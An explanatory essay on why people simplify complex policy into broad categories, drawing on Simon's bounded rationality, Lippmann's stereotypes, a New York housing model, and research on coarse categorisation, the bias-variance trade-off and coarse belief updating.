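# Why people simplify complex policy: limited reasoning, broad categories and the trade-off between overview and detail

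## What it means to think about policy in broad categories

Public policies have many parts and many effects, some of them slow to appear. Nobody who votes on, argues about or designs a policy considers all of these. People sort policies into a few broad categories, such as "regulation" or "tax cuts", and reason about the categories. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this habit, often under different names.

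A city council facing high rents might consider four measures. A rent cap would limit what landlords may charge. Looser zoning would let developers build more homes on the same land. Housing vouchers would pay part of the rent for poorer tenants, and building subsidies would give developers money or tax relief for building cheaper homes. A resident with a job, a family and perhaps an hour a month for local politics might group the cap, the vouchers and the subsidies as "government intervention" and looser zoning as "letting the market work".

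This sorting lets the resident decide only how far to trust the city government with housing, instead of working through the technicalities of four measures. An opinion about one measure carries over to the next, including measures the council has not thought of yet. The resident can also explain the position to a neighbour in a sentence. The sorting reflects a real similarity, since a cap, vouchers and subsidies all need officials to run them.

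Broad categories leave out the differences between the measures inside them. In *Affordable Housing and City Welfare*, Favilukis, Mabille and Van Nieuwerburgh (2022) built a mathematical model of the New York metropolitan area in which households decide where to live, how much to work and whether to leave, while rents and prices adjust. They then changed one policy at a time. In one run, they set aside a 50% larger share of rental floor space for rent-stabilised homes, whose rents must grow more slowly than market rents. In another, they spent $800 million on vouchers, paid for by higher income taxes. In a third, they let developers build 10% more housing in Manhattan.

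| Change in the New York model | The resident's category | Market rents, Manhattan | Market rents, suburbs | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rent-stabilised homes | Government intervention | +12.03% | +3.21% | +0.91% |
| More housing vouchers | Government intervention | +1.79% | +1.80% | 0.00% |
| Looser zoning | Letting the market work | −0.29% | +0.24% | +0.11% |

The welfare column gives the change in consumption that households would value as much as the policy, averaged over those who lived in the area beforehand. "Government intervention" includes both the measure with the largest gain in the table and one with no gain. It also includes the largest rise in market rents, so a resident who rents on the open market could reasonably rank the measures in the opposite order. *Return of Rent Control*, an announcement of an earlier version of the model, reports that tax credits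 for building may raise neither housing supply nor welfare once higher income taxes have to pay for them. "Rent cap" is also a broad label. When Favilukis and colleagues kept the amount of stabilised floor space the same but reserved it for low-income tenants, average welfare rose by 0.66%.

These results come from a model, and the gain from rent stabilisation depends heavily on its value as insurance for households that fall on hard times. Diamond, McQuade and Qian, whose work is discussed in the New York study, examined an actual expansion of rent control in San Francisco and found an overall loss. The figures therefore do not settle what a city should do, but they make it hard to believe that one verdict fits every policy called "government intervention".

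### Bounded rationality

The usual starting point for explaining why sensible people reason this way is Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which attacked the "economic man" of traditional theory. Economic man knows his options and their consequences, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option serves those preferences best. Simon wanted a theory of choice that assumed only the information and computing power people really have. He named the idea bounded rationality two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The term refers to reasoning and choice by agents with limited time, memory, information and computing power.

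Simon's model has a set of options, a smaller set that the person considers, a set of possible outcomes, and a value for each outcome. A mapping gives the outcomes that might follow from each option. A fully rational chooser must know this mapping and place a value on every outcome. In the most common version of the theory, the chooser also needs a probability for each outcome, and then picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is complex.

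Simon's alternative starts by reducing the values of outcomes to two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. At first, as far as the person knows, an option might lead to almost any outcome. The person picks out some outcomes that would be satisfactory, gathers information only about how the options relate to those outcomes, and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them. When options come up one at a time, the person takes the first that passes. This is called satisficing, though the 1955 paper does not use the word. The threshold for a satisfactory outcome is the person's aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

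One of Simon's examples is a house seller who considers any offer of $15,000 or more satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but cannot compare all the offers and choose the best if they arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next.

Chess illustrates how much effort the procedure can save. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By following roughly this procedure in two actual positions, he examined fewer than 100 lines. The player sorts positions into categories such as "clearly won", "clearly lost" and "won or drawn", but the method saves effort only if the positions that look clearly won make up a good share of those that really are won. Whether they do depends on the nature of chess, so even a well-designed procedure can't guarantee it.

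Simon admitted that his account of how people choose relied on "casual empiricism", and the argument that finite minds must simplify needs more support than the paper gives. He was clear that simplifying creates gaps between people's model and reality, and he expected those gaps to explain much of how organisations behave.

### Categories, partitions and mental models

A category is a set of cases that a person treats as alike for some purpose. For example, a rent cap and a housing voucher are alike to someone who asks whether the government is involved, but different to someone who asks whether landlords will collect less rent.

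A partition divides all the cases into categories so that each case falls in exactly one. There are fifteen ways to partition the city's four measures, from a single category that holds them all to four categories of one each. A coarse partition has few, broad categories and a fine one has many, narrow categories. If the resident splits vouchers off from the other two kinds of intervention, the new partition is finer than the old one. Two partitions with the same number of categories can also group the cases differently. Another resident might put looser zoning with building subsidies, as measures meant to add homes, and the cap with vouchers, as measures that change what tenants pay for homes. That partition also has two categories, but the first combines a "market" measure with a "government" one.

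People who think about policy in broad categories expect much the same result from every policy in a category. In Simon's terms, their mapping from options to outcomes is no more detailed than the categories themselves.

A mental model is a person's picture of what causes what in some domain, which they use to predict and explain. It includes more than categories. Two residents may group the four measures in the same way and still disagree about all of them, because one believes that intervention protects tenants from landlords and the other believes that it deters builders.

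### What makes policy complex

Housing policy has many parts, and it is hard to analyse mainly because they interact. In the New York model, the voucher programme helps poor households a great deal but yields no average gain, mostly because of effects outside housing. Income taxes pay for the vouchers, which creates a feedback loop. Higher taxes drive some highly productive households out of the area, so the tax rate has to rise further to bring in the same money, and more of them leave. When Favilukis and colleagues removed migration from the model, the programme produced an average gain of 0.53%.

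The departures are an equilibrium effect, the part of a policy's result that comes from people changing their behaviour in response to it. The term "housing voucher" gives no hint of this effect, so to notice it a resident would have to think about tax and migration at the same time as rent.

Delay makes such effects even harder to notice. In the New York model, a stabilised tenant's discount grows with every year in the home, while many tenants' incomes also rise, so over time fewer of the homes are occupied by the people who need them most. Autor, Palmer and Pathak studied the end of rent control in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and found that property values were still responding over the following decade. By then a voter may have moved away or credited the change to something else.

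Field studies of rent control point to a similar spread of effects. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, counted the findings of some two hundred works. Of 65 studies of rents in controlled homes, 56 found that control lowered them. Of 17 studies of rents in uncontrolled homes, 14 found that control raised them, and 12 of 16 studies of supply found a reduction. These counts don't reflect the size of each effect or the quality of each study. The publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, is a free-market think tank, although Kholodilin's underlying review appeared in the *Journal of Housing Economics*. With those reservations, the counts suggest that rent control mostly lowers rents for the tenants it covers, as its supporters want, but also tends to raise rents in other homes and reduce supply, as its opponents fear.

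People also disagree about goals, and more facts will not always settle the disagreement. Kholodilin notes that some people welcome higher home ownership or lower inequality while others do not, and calls this a matter of political values. Simon recognized that a single person may also care about several things that have no common measure. He suggested setting a satisfactory level for each and looking for an option that meets them all. The resident then does not have to decide how large a rise in market rents to accept for a given gain in welfare. However, there may be no option that meets every level, or there may be several.

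### Lippmann's pictures and stereotypes

More than thirty years before Simon's paper, the American journalist Walter Lippmann had made this argument about politics in *Public Opinion* (1922). He wrote that the world citizens must judge is "altogether too big, too complex, and too fleeting for direct acquaintance". They act on a simpler picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment, but their actions have consequences in the real one. His opening example is an island that had no cable and received mail once every sixty days. In 1914, its English, French and German residents lived as friends for six weeks without knowing that their countries were at war.

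Well-informed people simplify too. Lippmann borrows a character from a Sinclair Lewis novel, Miss Sherwin of Gopher Prairie, who tries to picture the war in France. She cannot imagine three million men, so she imagines the French commander Joffre and the Kaiser fighting a duel. Professional soldiers cannot imagine three million men either, so they think of two hundred divisions. Both pictures leave out nearly everything, but an officer can work out much more from the divisions than anyone can from the duel, because he can add them up, move them on a map and notice when there are too few.

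Lippmann called the ready-made pieces of such pictures stereotypes. These are fixed impressions, mostly learned from other people, that shape what a person notices before any reasoning starts. He argued that people hold on to stereotypes partly to save effort, because seeing everything freshly and in detail is exhausting. He thought stereotypes also defend a person's position in society and self-respect, so a challenge to them feels like an attack. When a fact does not fit a stereotype, someone who holds it only to save effort can adjust it, while someone with a strong interest in keeping it will call the fact an exception or discredit the witness.

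Lippmann applied this to the two categories the city resident uses. Believers in laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave the economy alone, assume that people left free to act will end up in harmony. Collectivists assume that socialist officials will be efficient and wise. At some point, followers of each doctrine stop asking how the result they expect will come about and trust that it will. Lippmann thought this blind spot was useful to them, since doubt would weaken their purpose. His historical examples and anecdotes are sharply observed, but he chose them to fit his argument, so they cannot establish how common this kind of thinking is.

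### Simplification, ignorance, error and abstraction

Simplification is different from ignorance and error, though easily confused with them. A resident who has never heard that income taxes would pay for the vouchers is ignorant of a fact. One who is sure that rent caps usually fail to lower rents even in the capped homes is in error, if Kholodilin's count is a fair guide. A third resident, who may know both facts but still decides by asking only whether the measure is "government intervention", is simplifying, and repeating the facts to that resident will change little.

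Real opinions mix the three. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) surveyed urban and suburban residents and found that only a minority expected a large addition to a region's housing to lower prices or rents. The minority was 30 to 40% in an earlier version, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024). This looks like an error, though the beliefs were weak and unstable, which suggests that people had given the matter little thought. Respondents understood supply and demand well enough in other markets. They consistently blamed developers and landlords for high housing prices, which looks more like simplification, with one kind of actor standing in for a whole market.

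Scientists also leave things out deliberately. Favilukis and colleagues state that they omit economy-wide risk because it is not central to their question, and that they do not ask whether housing policy is the best way to help the poor. A reader can dispute such a choice or add back what was left out. Including migration, for example, changed the result for vouchers.

This kind of abstraction can leave out as much as a stereotype does. Lippmann used the word "fictions" for ideas ranging from hallucinations to scientific models, and held that a fiction does not mislead as long as its user can allow for how far it departs from the facts. People easily forget to make that allowance. According to Lippmann, the older economists drew a simplified diagram of capitalists, workers and consumers to help themselves think, and large parts of the public came to take it for a description of the world.

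The resident who groups four housing measures into two categories may therefore have left out details that make no difference, or details that determine whether rents go up. When does leaving out detail help a person understand a policy well enough to predict and explain what it will do, and when does it make that harder?

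## The argument that finite minds must simplify

Simon and Lippmann both thought that people have no choice but to simplify. A full version of their case has four premises:

1. The possible combinations of policies and circumstances far outnumber what a mind can store or compare.
2. Experience covers only a few of those combinations.
3. Judging a policy requires predictions about combinations that nobody has seen yet.
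4. Such predictions require treating some cases as alike.

The conclusion is that limited minds must use categories coarser than the facts. Each premise is roughly true, but because of the exceptions, the premises support only a weaker conclusion.

### More combinations than a mind can compare

A government that can adopt or reject each of 20 measures has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible packages. Someone who considered one package a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to get through them. If they also had to consider each package under every combination of ten yes-or-no facts about the economy, such as whether interest rates are rising, there would be more than a billion cases.

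These numbers matter only if the measures interact. If each measure had the same effect whatever else the government did, 20 judgements would cover every package, because a person could add up the separate effects. If measures interacted only in pairs, the 190 possible pairs would raise the total to 210 judgements. Many systems consist of nearly separate parts, and most of the 190 interactions may be tiny. But somebody has to find the ones that aren't, and they can be hard to spot, like the link between housing vouchers and migration in the New York model.

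Even 210 judgements are far too many to think about at once. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is small. *Getting the Picture*, by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that it holds about seven items and Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate of about four.

Akerlof and colleagues show that a small working memory does not by itself stop a person from reaching the right answer. In their model, a person can know any number of facts but combine only a few at a time. Each step turns those few facts into one conclusion, which the person then uses in place of the facts. If an answer depends on *s* facts and the person can combine *L* at once, the minimum number of steps is (*s* − 1)/(*L* − 1), rounded up.

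In their example, a Mr. Green must decide whether to take a $400,000 capital gain this year or next. The answer depends on eleven facts about his income and the tax rules. Someone who could combine all eleven in one step would see that waiting saves $5,000. Someone who can combine five at a time needs three steps, and someone who can combine two needs ten. By the same formula, if an answer depended on all 210 judgements about a policy package, someone who can combine four at a time would need at least 70 steps. A person could do this with pencil and paper in a tedious afternoon.

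The formula assumes that the person has every useful intermediate concept, such as "the amount that the minimum tax applies to". People who lack those concepts need more steps or never reach the answer. Akerlof and colleagues illustrate this with a 1973 experiment in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly and novices about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, both groups placed about three correctly. The experts had learned patterns that let them remember several pieces as one item. Within a limit of four items, someone with good concepts can therefore handle much more detail than someone without them.

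### Predicting cases nobody has seen

The second premise is hard to dispute. If fifty states each tried a new package every year for a century, with no package tried twice, they would have tried 5,000, fewer than one in 200 of the possible packages of 20 measures. The economy would also have changed in the meantime.

People can look up what happened elsewhere. Kholodilin's count of rent control findings, for example, provides far more evidence than a resident could get from living in one city. But an old rent cap is evidence about a new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the resident still has to judge whether they are.

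The third premise has exceptions. Someone who opposes rent caps because they interfere with property rights doesn't need to predict what a cap would do. A voter who has no idea what it would do can abstain. Voters can also delegate the question to a councillor, a tenants' union or an expert, in which case they judge whom to trust instead of predicting the policy's effects.

Individuals can avoid the problem in these ways, but a city still has to decide. A council that abstains has in effect chosen the package with no new measures. The experts have finite minds too. A computer can score a million packages quickly, but the people who write its scoring formula have to simplify, as Favilukis and colleagues did. Delegation can greatly improve the result, because the experts may have more time and better concepts, but they still have to simplify.

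The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can overlook differences between cases without sorting the cases into categories. They do have to overlook some differences, since no two cases are the same in every respect and a person who refused to overlook any could learn nothing from the past. Suppose a resident remembers three cases: a rent cap much like the proposed one, which raised market rents by 6%; a milder cap, which raised them by 2%; and a voucher scheme, which left them unchanged. Without drawing a line between relevant and irrelevant cases, the resident weights these three at 60%, 30% and 10%, according to how closely they resemble the proposal, and predicts a rise of 4.2%.

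People can also simplify by using a general rule. Akerlof and colleagues describe a consumer who knows how satisfying some products were, infers how each feature contributes, and uses that rule to predict how satisfying an untried product will be. But people can infer only the kinds of rule they can think of. A consumer who always adds up the features' separate contributions will misjudge products whose features work better together. Similarly, a voter who adds up the effects of separate measures will miss how those measures interact.

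Comparing individual cases takes a good memory and some patience, and finding a rule takes data. Using a category takes much less effort, because people need to remember only one result for it. The four premises therefore imply that people must disregard some differences, and that broad categories are a convenient way to do it.

### Some categories, but not necessarily these

Even people who must use categories don't have to use the familiar ones. Someone limited to two categories can divide the city's four housing measures in seven ways, and 20 measures in 524,287 ways. A small working memory is no reason to choose "government intervention" and "letting the market work" over any other pair.

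An example from Akerlof and colleagues shows how much the choice of concepts matters. Ms. Lodge wants to rent a house. It must have a garage and be either urban and near cafés or suburban with a garden. She can combine only two facts at once, so she can reject a house without a garage but can never confirm that a house is suitable, which takes three facts. Two extra concepts let her judge every house correctly: "good urban location", for an urban house near cafés, and "good suburban location", for a suburban house with a garden. A concept such as "has cafés nearby or a garden" would be just as simple but would not help, because it would include an urban house with a garden and no cafés nearby, which does not meet her requirements.

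Ms. Lodge's two concepts leave out only details that no longer affect her decision. By that standard, "government intervention" is a poor category for someone who rents on the open market in Manhattan. In the New York model, vouchers affect market rents there much more like looser zoning than like rent stabilisation. If this renter can manage only two categories, she would do better to group vouchers with zoning. A taxpayer or a tenant in a stabilised flat might want a different division.

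### Is a coarse thinker irrational?

A resident who overlooks the difference between vouchers and rent caps is making a mistake by the standard of Simon's "economic man". Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, instead treat human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. By this standard, the best way to think about a problem is roughly the one that leads to decisions with the highest expected value, after subtracting the value of the time and mental effort the thinking uses.

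Suppose using four housing categories instead of two would improve a resident's decisions by an expected $30, but would take three more hours, which the resident values at $15 each. Two categories are then better. If the resident joined the city council and the decisions became a hundred times as important, four categories would be better. Lieder and Griffiths argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

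One objection is that finding the best way to think may be harder than solving the original problem. The resident can't know that finer categories are worth $30 without some idea of what they would reveal. Akerlof and colleagues concede this about their own model, saying it would be unrealistic to suppose that a limited mind literally picks the best concepts. They suggest instead that people's concepts evolve towards useful ones. This is plausible for chess players, who lose games when their concepts are bad, but less so for voters, who may never learn what a policy did. Another objection is that a theorist who decides how much effort thinking takes after seeing how people behave can make almost any habit look optimal. The approach is informative only when there is independent evidence for the assumed effort.

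In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the rationality of the inquiry that produced it. Inquiry is an activity, and he holds that the right inquiry is the one that promotes the most value. In his own summary on The Brains Blog, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he adds that a rational inquirer must also act for the reasons that make the inquiry right. The resident's belief that vouchers and rent caps have much the same effects may therefore be unjustified, even if it was rational to spend only an hour a month on local politics. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)*, also on The Brains Blog, Thorstad says that people could have avoided many irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally.

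The need to simplify doesn't excuse every shortcut. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, Thorstad compares someone who assumes that a tree in a familiar town is a pine with someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both rely on what is usual, but Thorstad might defend the first person and would not defend the second, whose assumption risks far more harm. Similarly, the category "government intervention" might be good enough for choosing which newspaper article to read, but not for deciding whether thousands of tenants keep their homes.

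In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of the book, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting their time, but they can still weigh the counterevidence well or badly. Thorstad replies that whether an inquiry is good or bad as an inquiry doesn't settle what the person ought to have done.

Z Quanbeck's objection is a bigger problem for anyone defending coarse thinkers. Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's demanding standard undermines the attempt to show that apparently biased inquiry is rational. If only the best inquiry is right, a resident with decent categories falls short if they could have managed slightly better ones. In a 2024 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Thorstad says he still wants to work on how, if at all, it can be rational to fail to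 maximise what matters.

### Evidence that difficulty pushes people towards categories

If limited capacity makes people rely on categories, they should rely on them more when a problem is harder. In *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025) tested this with company earnings. Before a company announces its earnings per share, analysts publish forecasts. Journalists then report the actual figure and whether the company "beat" or "missed" the average forecast. An investor can respond to how far earnings were from the forecast or to the category.

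In their model, an investor's reaction is a weighted average of the usual reaction to the category and a careful but imprecise estimate of what the number implies. The harder the estimate is to make, the less weight it gets. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which a beat usually raises the share price by 3% and a miss lowers it by 3%.

| Weight on the careful estimate | Reaction to a small miss | Reaction to a small beat | Reaction to a large beat |
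|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0% | +1.0% | +6.0% |
| 80% | −1.4% | +1.4% | +5.4% |
| 40% | −2.2% | +2.2% | +4.2% |

As the problem gets harder, the gap between a small miss and a small beat widens from 2 to 4.4 percentage points, while the gap between a small and a large beat shrinks from 5 to 2. People react more to whether a result is a miss or a beat, and less to how large the miss or beat is.

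Graeber and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 176,000 announcements by over 6,000 companies between 1986 and 2019. They measured each surprise as a share of the stock price, and the stock's return over five trading days minus the market's return. Returns differed on average by 8.56 percentage points between a miss of 1% and a beat of 1%, but by only 0.3 points between a beat of 1% and a beat of 2%.

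The researchers then compared stocks that were easy and hard to value. A stock counted as hard to value when a standard method, based on other companies in its industry, gave a wide range of estimates. For surprises within 0.2% of the stock price, returns were about 13% more sensitive to the surprise when uncertainty about the stock's value was one standard deviation above average. They were about 13% less sensitive when the analysis included surprises of up to 5%.

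Another possible explanation is that a narrow miss may be a sign of deeper trouble, since managers sometimes adjust their accounts to beat a forecast narrowly. But Graeber and colleagues found no pronounced difference between hard-to-value and other stocks in how often earnings landed just above the forecast. They also found that sensitivity near the line fell when analysts disagreed about the forecast. This is what one would expect if the category itself matters, because disagreement makes it less clear what counts as a beat.

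Their experiment is better evidence about cause. In December 2024 they asked American investors to predict how real companies' share prices would react to invented earnings results. Half the investors also had to read irrelevant company history, such as the origins of Darden Restaurants in the Red Lobster chain, and answer within 40 seconds to stay eligible for a bonus. Among the 897 investors in the final sample, those with this harder task were 50% more sensitive to surprises closest to the line and 20% less sensitive over the full range. The harder task was assigned at random, so differences in motive cannot explain the result.

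Experience also played a part in the market data, where investors distinguished more finely between surprises of a size that had been common in the past. The past frequency of each size accounted for about half of the jump between misses and beats, so not all of it comes from the categories themselves.

People also sort evidence into two groups when they aren't rushed. In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) report six studies with 1,851 participants, who tended to reduce a range of data to two categories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people each read 17 claims on a topic. For example, one group of scientists might have found that a medicine made hunger 2 times more likely, and another that it made hunger 4 times less likely. People's overall impressions followed the number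 of claims on each side, with strong and weak claims counting the same, so nine weak findings would outweigh eight strong ones.

Fisher and Keil found the same bias when people read bar charts and when they decided on public policy. They suspect it is a shortcut for handling large amounts of information. But a bar chart keeps all the data in view, so limited memory can't be the whole explanation. People seem to sometimes use two categories even when they could easily do better.

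### From investors to voters

The earnings results should apply best to political news that has a number and a familiar dividing line, such as whether unemployment rose or fell, or whether the budget is in surplus or deficit. If voters are like investors, they will react strongly to the direction of such a figure and weakly to its size, especially when they find the economy hard to follow. Graeber and colleagues did not test this, and their percentages don't show how large the effect would be among voters.

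Unlike beating a forecast, "government intervention" isn't defined by a cutoff on a numerical scale. Investors also see thousands of beats and misses and can learn what each is usually worth, whereas voters see few rent caps, whose effects arrive slowly and are hard to separate from everything else that is happening. Graeber and colleagues note that their result might reverse where people know the numbers better than the categories. In *Responding to Surprises in a Complex World*, a discussion of an earlier version of their study, Lazarus (2024) asks whether the categories people use are objectively relevant to their goals. Beating a forecast is at least some evidence about a company's value, but whether a policy counts as intervention may be no evidence about what a particular voter wants to know. It is therefore reasonable to expect difficulty to push voters towards categories too, but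 not to expect those categories to be as informative as investors' are.

Akerlof and colleagues apply their model to a voter, Mr. Judge, who is considering a politician with seven characteristics, each good or bad. He calls the politician a "good egg" if at most two are bad and a "bad egg" if at most two are good. He has seen two good characteristics and two bad ones, but can think about only two at once. Of the 128 possible politicians, 29 are good eggs. If he starts with the two good characteristics, 32 possibilities remain and 16 of them are good eggs, which in the model is enough for him to settle on "good egg". If he starts with the two bad characteristics, he settles on "bad egg". If the first verdict then stays in his mind whenever he thinks about the politician, he never reaches the other one. His opinion therefore depends on the order in which he considered the evidence, even though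 the evidence is evenly balanced.

The same limit can consistently favour one kind of option. In another example, a shopper compares two suits on five attributes. The first suit is much better on one attribute, worse on the other four and slightly worse overall. A shopper who can combine only two ratings may choose it every time, because its advantage is easy to see and the other suit's advantages are scattered. These results describe hypothetical people and depend on how much evidence a person in the model needs before reaching a conclusion. Still, rent control has roughly this structure. Its main benefit, lower rents in the homes it covers, is a single, easily grasped fact, while its costs are spread over other tenants, future building and later years.

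## What broad categories gain and lose

A small working memory is one reason to use broad categories. Scarce evidence is another, and it would affect even someone with a perfect memory. A broad category contains more past cases than a narrow one, so chance events in any single case affect its average less. But those cases also differ more from one another, so the average fits each of them less well. In a simple example of this forest-and-trees trade-off, we can calculate when the gain is larger than the loss.

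### Two kinds of city

Suppose a rent cap raises market rents by 8% in cities with little land left to build on and by 4% in cities with plenty. A researcher who doesn't know these figures has *n* studies of each kind of city. Each study's estimate is the true effect for its kind of city plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error) of *s* percentage points. The two true effects differ by *d* percentage points, here 4.

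The researcher can use a fine partition and average the studies of each kind of city separately, or use a coarse one, average all 2*n* studies together and apply the result to both kinds.

Statisticians often judge such methods by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Here it equals squared bias plus variance. Bias is error from a model too simple for the facts, and variance is error from fitting chance patterns in limited data.

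The separate estimates are unbiased, and averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, so the mean squared error of each estimate is *s*²/*n*. The pooled estimate averages twice as many studies, which halves the variance to *s*²/(2*n*). But its expected value is the midpoint, 6%, which is *d*/2 away from the truth for each kind of city. This bias adds *d*²/4, making the mean squared error *d*²/4 + *s*²/(2*n*). Pooling is therefore more accurate when *d*² is less than 2*s*²/*n*.

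If *s* is 10 and there are eight studies of each kind, the separate estimates have an error of 12.5 and the pooled estimate has a lower error of 4 + 6.25 = 10.25. With 50 studies of each kind, the separate estimates have an error of 2 and the pooled estimate has a higher error of 4 + 1 = 5. Pooling gives the lower error with up to 12 studies of each kind, and separate estimates do with 13 or more.

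More studies reduce the variance but not the bias. A researcher who always pools would still be 2 points out for both kinds of city, however many studies they collected, and could not tell from the average that anything was wrong.

How broad categories should be depends on how much evidence is available. A resident who has heard of only a few rent caps should use broader categories than housing ministry officials with hundreds of records, even if they are equally clever and want to know the same thing.

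### Keeping part of the difference

The researcher can also use shrinkage, which means starting from the pooled average and keeping only part of the difference between the two kinds of city. The best share to keep is *d*²/(*d*² + 2*s*²/*n*). With eight studies of each kind, that is 16/41, or about 39%. If the studies average 9% for one kind of city and 3% for the other, the pooled average is 6% and the shrunken estimates are about 7.2% and 4.8%.

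| Studies of each kind | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, shrunken | Share of difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 29 | 28.4 | 14% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 10.25 | 8.7 | 39% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 62% |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 80% |

Shrinkage beats both other methods in every row, but its formula includes *d*, which the researcher doesn't know. A rough guess is often enough. With eight studies of each kind, any guess for *d* above zero and below about 9.4 points gives better estimates than either pooling or separating.

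Separating the two kinds of city takes more work than using a single category, because the researcher has to keep track of both kinds and the overall average instead of just one number.

### Where to draw the lines

Real cases rarely fall into two clear kinds, so people also have to decide where to draw the line between categories. Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, considers someone who sees one feature of a case, such as a city's size, and has to predict another, such as what a rent cap will do there. The person predicts the average result of past cases in the same category. The best categories are broader when similar-looking cases have more varied results (corresponding to a larger *s*). They are narrower when the true average changes more with city size (corresponding to a larger *d*) and when there are more past cases.

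Mohlin also finds that categories should be narrower where cases are common. If most of the evidence comes from mid-sized cities, it might be best to split those cities into several categories and group the few very large ones into one.

Some psychologists think people form categories in roughly this way. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an earlier theory in which people learn the categories that minimise the mean squared error of their predictions, but can consider only one way of grouping things at a time.

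*A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) instead assumes that a person has a fixed number of categories. In its main example, an employer with three categories has dealt with 90 white workers and 10 black workers, and half of each group is highly skilled. Race and skill each take the value 0 or 1, and the best categories minimise the total distance between each worker and the average of that worker's category.

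The best solution puts highly skilled white workers in one category, less skilled white workers in another, and all the black workers in the third. The ten black workers are each half a point from their category's average skill, for a total distance of 5. Combining the less skilled workers of both races would give a total of 9. Even without disliking any black workers, the employer therefore expects all of them, including the highly skilled ones, to have their category's average skill.

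By this measure, combining two groups of *a* and *b* members that differ on *h* features adds 2*hab*/(*a* + *b*) to the total, so combining small, similar groups adds the least. Suppose a voter with three categories has followed 45 tax cuts, 45 tax rises, five rent caps and five voucher schemes, and rent caps differ from vouchers on one feature. The voter would do best to combine the caps and the vouchers. People might therefore have their crudest categories for the policies they know least about, which are often the new ones.

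More experience helps less in this model than in Mohlin's. If the employer meets 1,000 workers in the same proportions, the best three categories stay the same and the predictions are no more accurate. More evidence helps only a person who can use more categories. Fryer and Jackson also show that meeting more members of one group can make predictions about that group worse. As the group grows, keeping it with a large, similar group can produce too much error, and it may be best to group it with smaller groups instead, one of which is very different.

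Fewer categories can even lead to better decisions. Fryer and Jackson (2003) point out in *Categorical Cognition*, an earlier version of the work, that an employer with only two categories would sort workers by skill alone and so would not discriminate. The employer with three categories sorts by race because the measure gives mistakes about race and skill equal weight. If being right about skill were more than 1.8 times as valuable as being right about race, sorting by skill would be better with three categories too.

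### Other reasons to be coarse

Al-Najjar and Pai (2014) study people who could use a fine rule but choose a coarse one because they worry about overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in past data for real ones. In their theory, how coarse a rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data.

They also find that people may choose a coarser rule when the stakes are higher. If people used broad categories only to save effort, they would choose finer rules when they had more to lose. But extra effort can't make up for missing evidence, and a person with a lot to lose may be especially wary of a pattern that rests on three or four cases.

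*Categorization and Coordination* adds a social reason for using broad categories. People may want their predictions to match other people's. In the example of the two kinds of city, suppose two researchers each have their own 50 studies of each kind. If both use separate estimates, the average squared gap between their answers is 4. If both pool the two kinds, the gap falls to 2, because they share the same bias and it cancels out. Pooling is less accurate, with an error of 5 instead of 2, but people who cared more than one and a half times as much about agreeing as about being right would still prefer it. Members of a political party or a coalition government might sometimes be in that position.

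People can also use broad categories without losing much detail if they combine several sets of them. Mandler (2020), in *Coarse, Efficient Decision-Making*, finds that deciding takes the least effort when people use many criteria that each sort the options into a few groups. Someone choosing a film might group films by genre and again by director. Similarly, a resident could ask whether a housing measure adds homes, whether it costs taxpayers money and whether it helps current tenants. These three yes-or-no questions distinguish eight kinds of measure.

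### Beliefs that move in jumps

People can also sort their confidence into broad categories. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that someone should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, models a person who can hold only some of the possible beliefs. The person divides the probabilities into ranges, works out which range the exact probability falls in, and adopts the belief that represents that range.

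Suppose a voter can put the chance that a rent cap does more good than harm at only 20%, 50% or 80%. The voter rounds any exact probability below 35% to 20%, any above 65% to 80%, and anything in between to 50%. The table shows what happens if the voter starts at 50%.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the cap does good | Exact probability | Voter's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 60% | 50% |
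| 2 times | 67% | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% | 80% |

The voter ignores the weakest evidence, overreacts to moderate evidence and underreacts to the strongest. An observer might call the voter stubborn one day and gullible the next, although the voter followed the same procedure both times.

The timing of evidence also affects whether a voter changes their mind. Two independent pieces of the weakest evidence imply a probability of 69%, so a voter who considers them together moves to 80%. If the voter instead hears them a year apart, and starts each time from their current belief, they stay at 50%. Evidence about policy often arrives in small pieces, so a voter who updates this way could hear a strong case for changing their mind and never change it.

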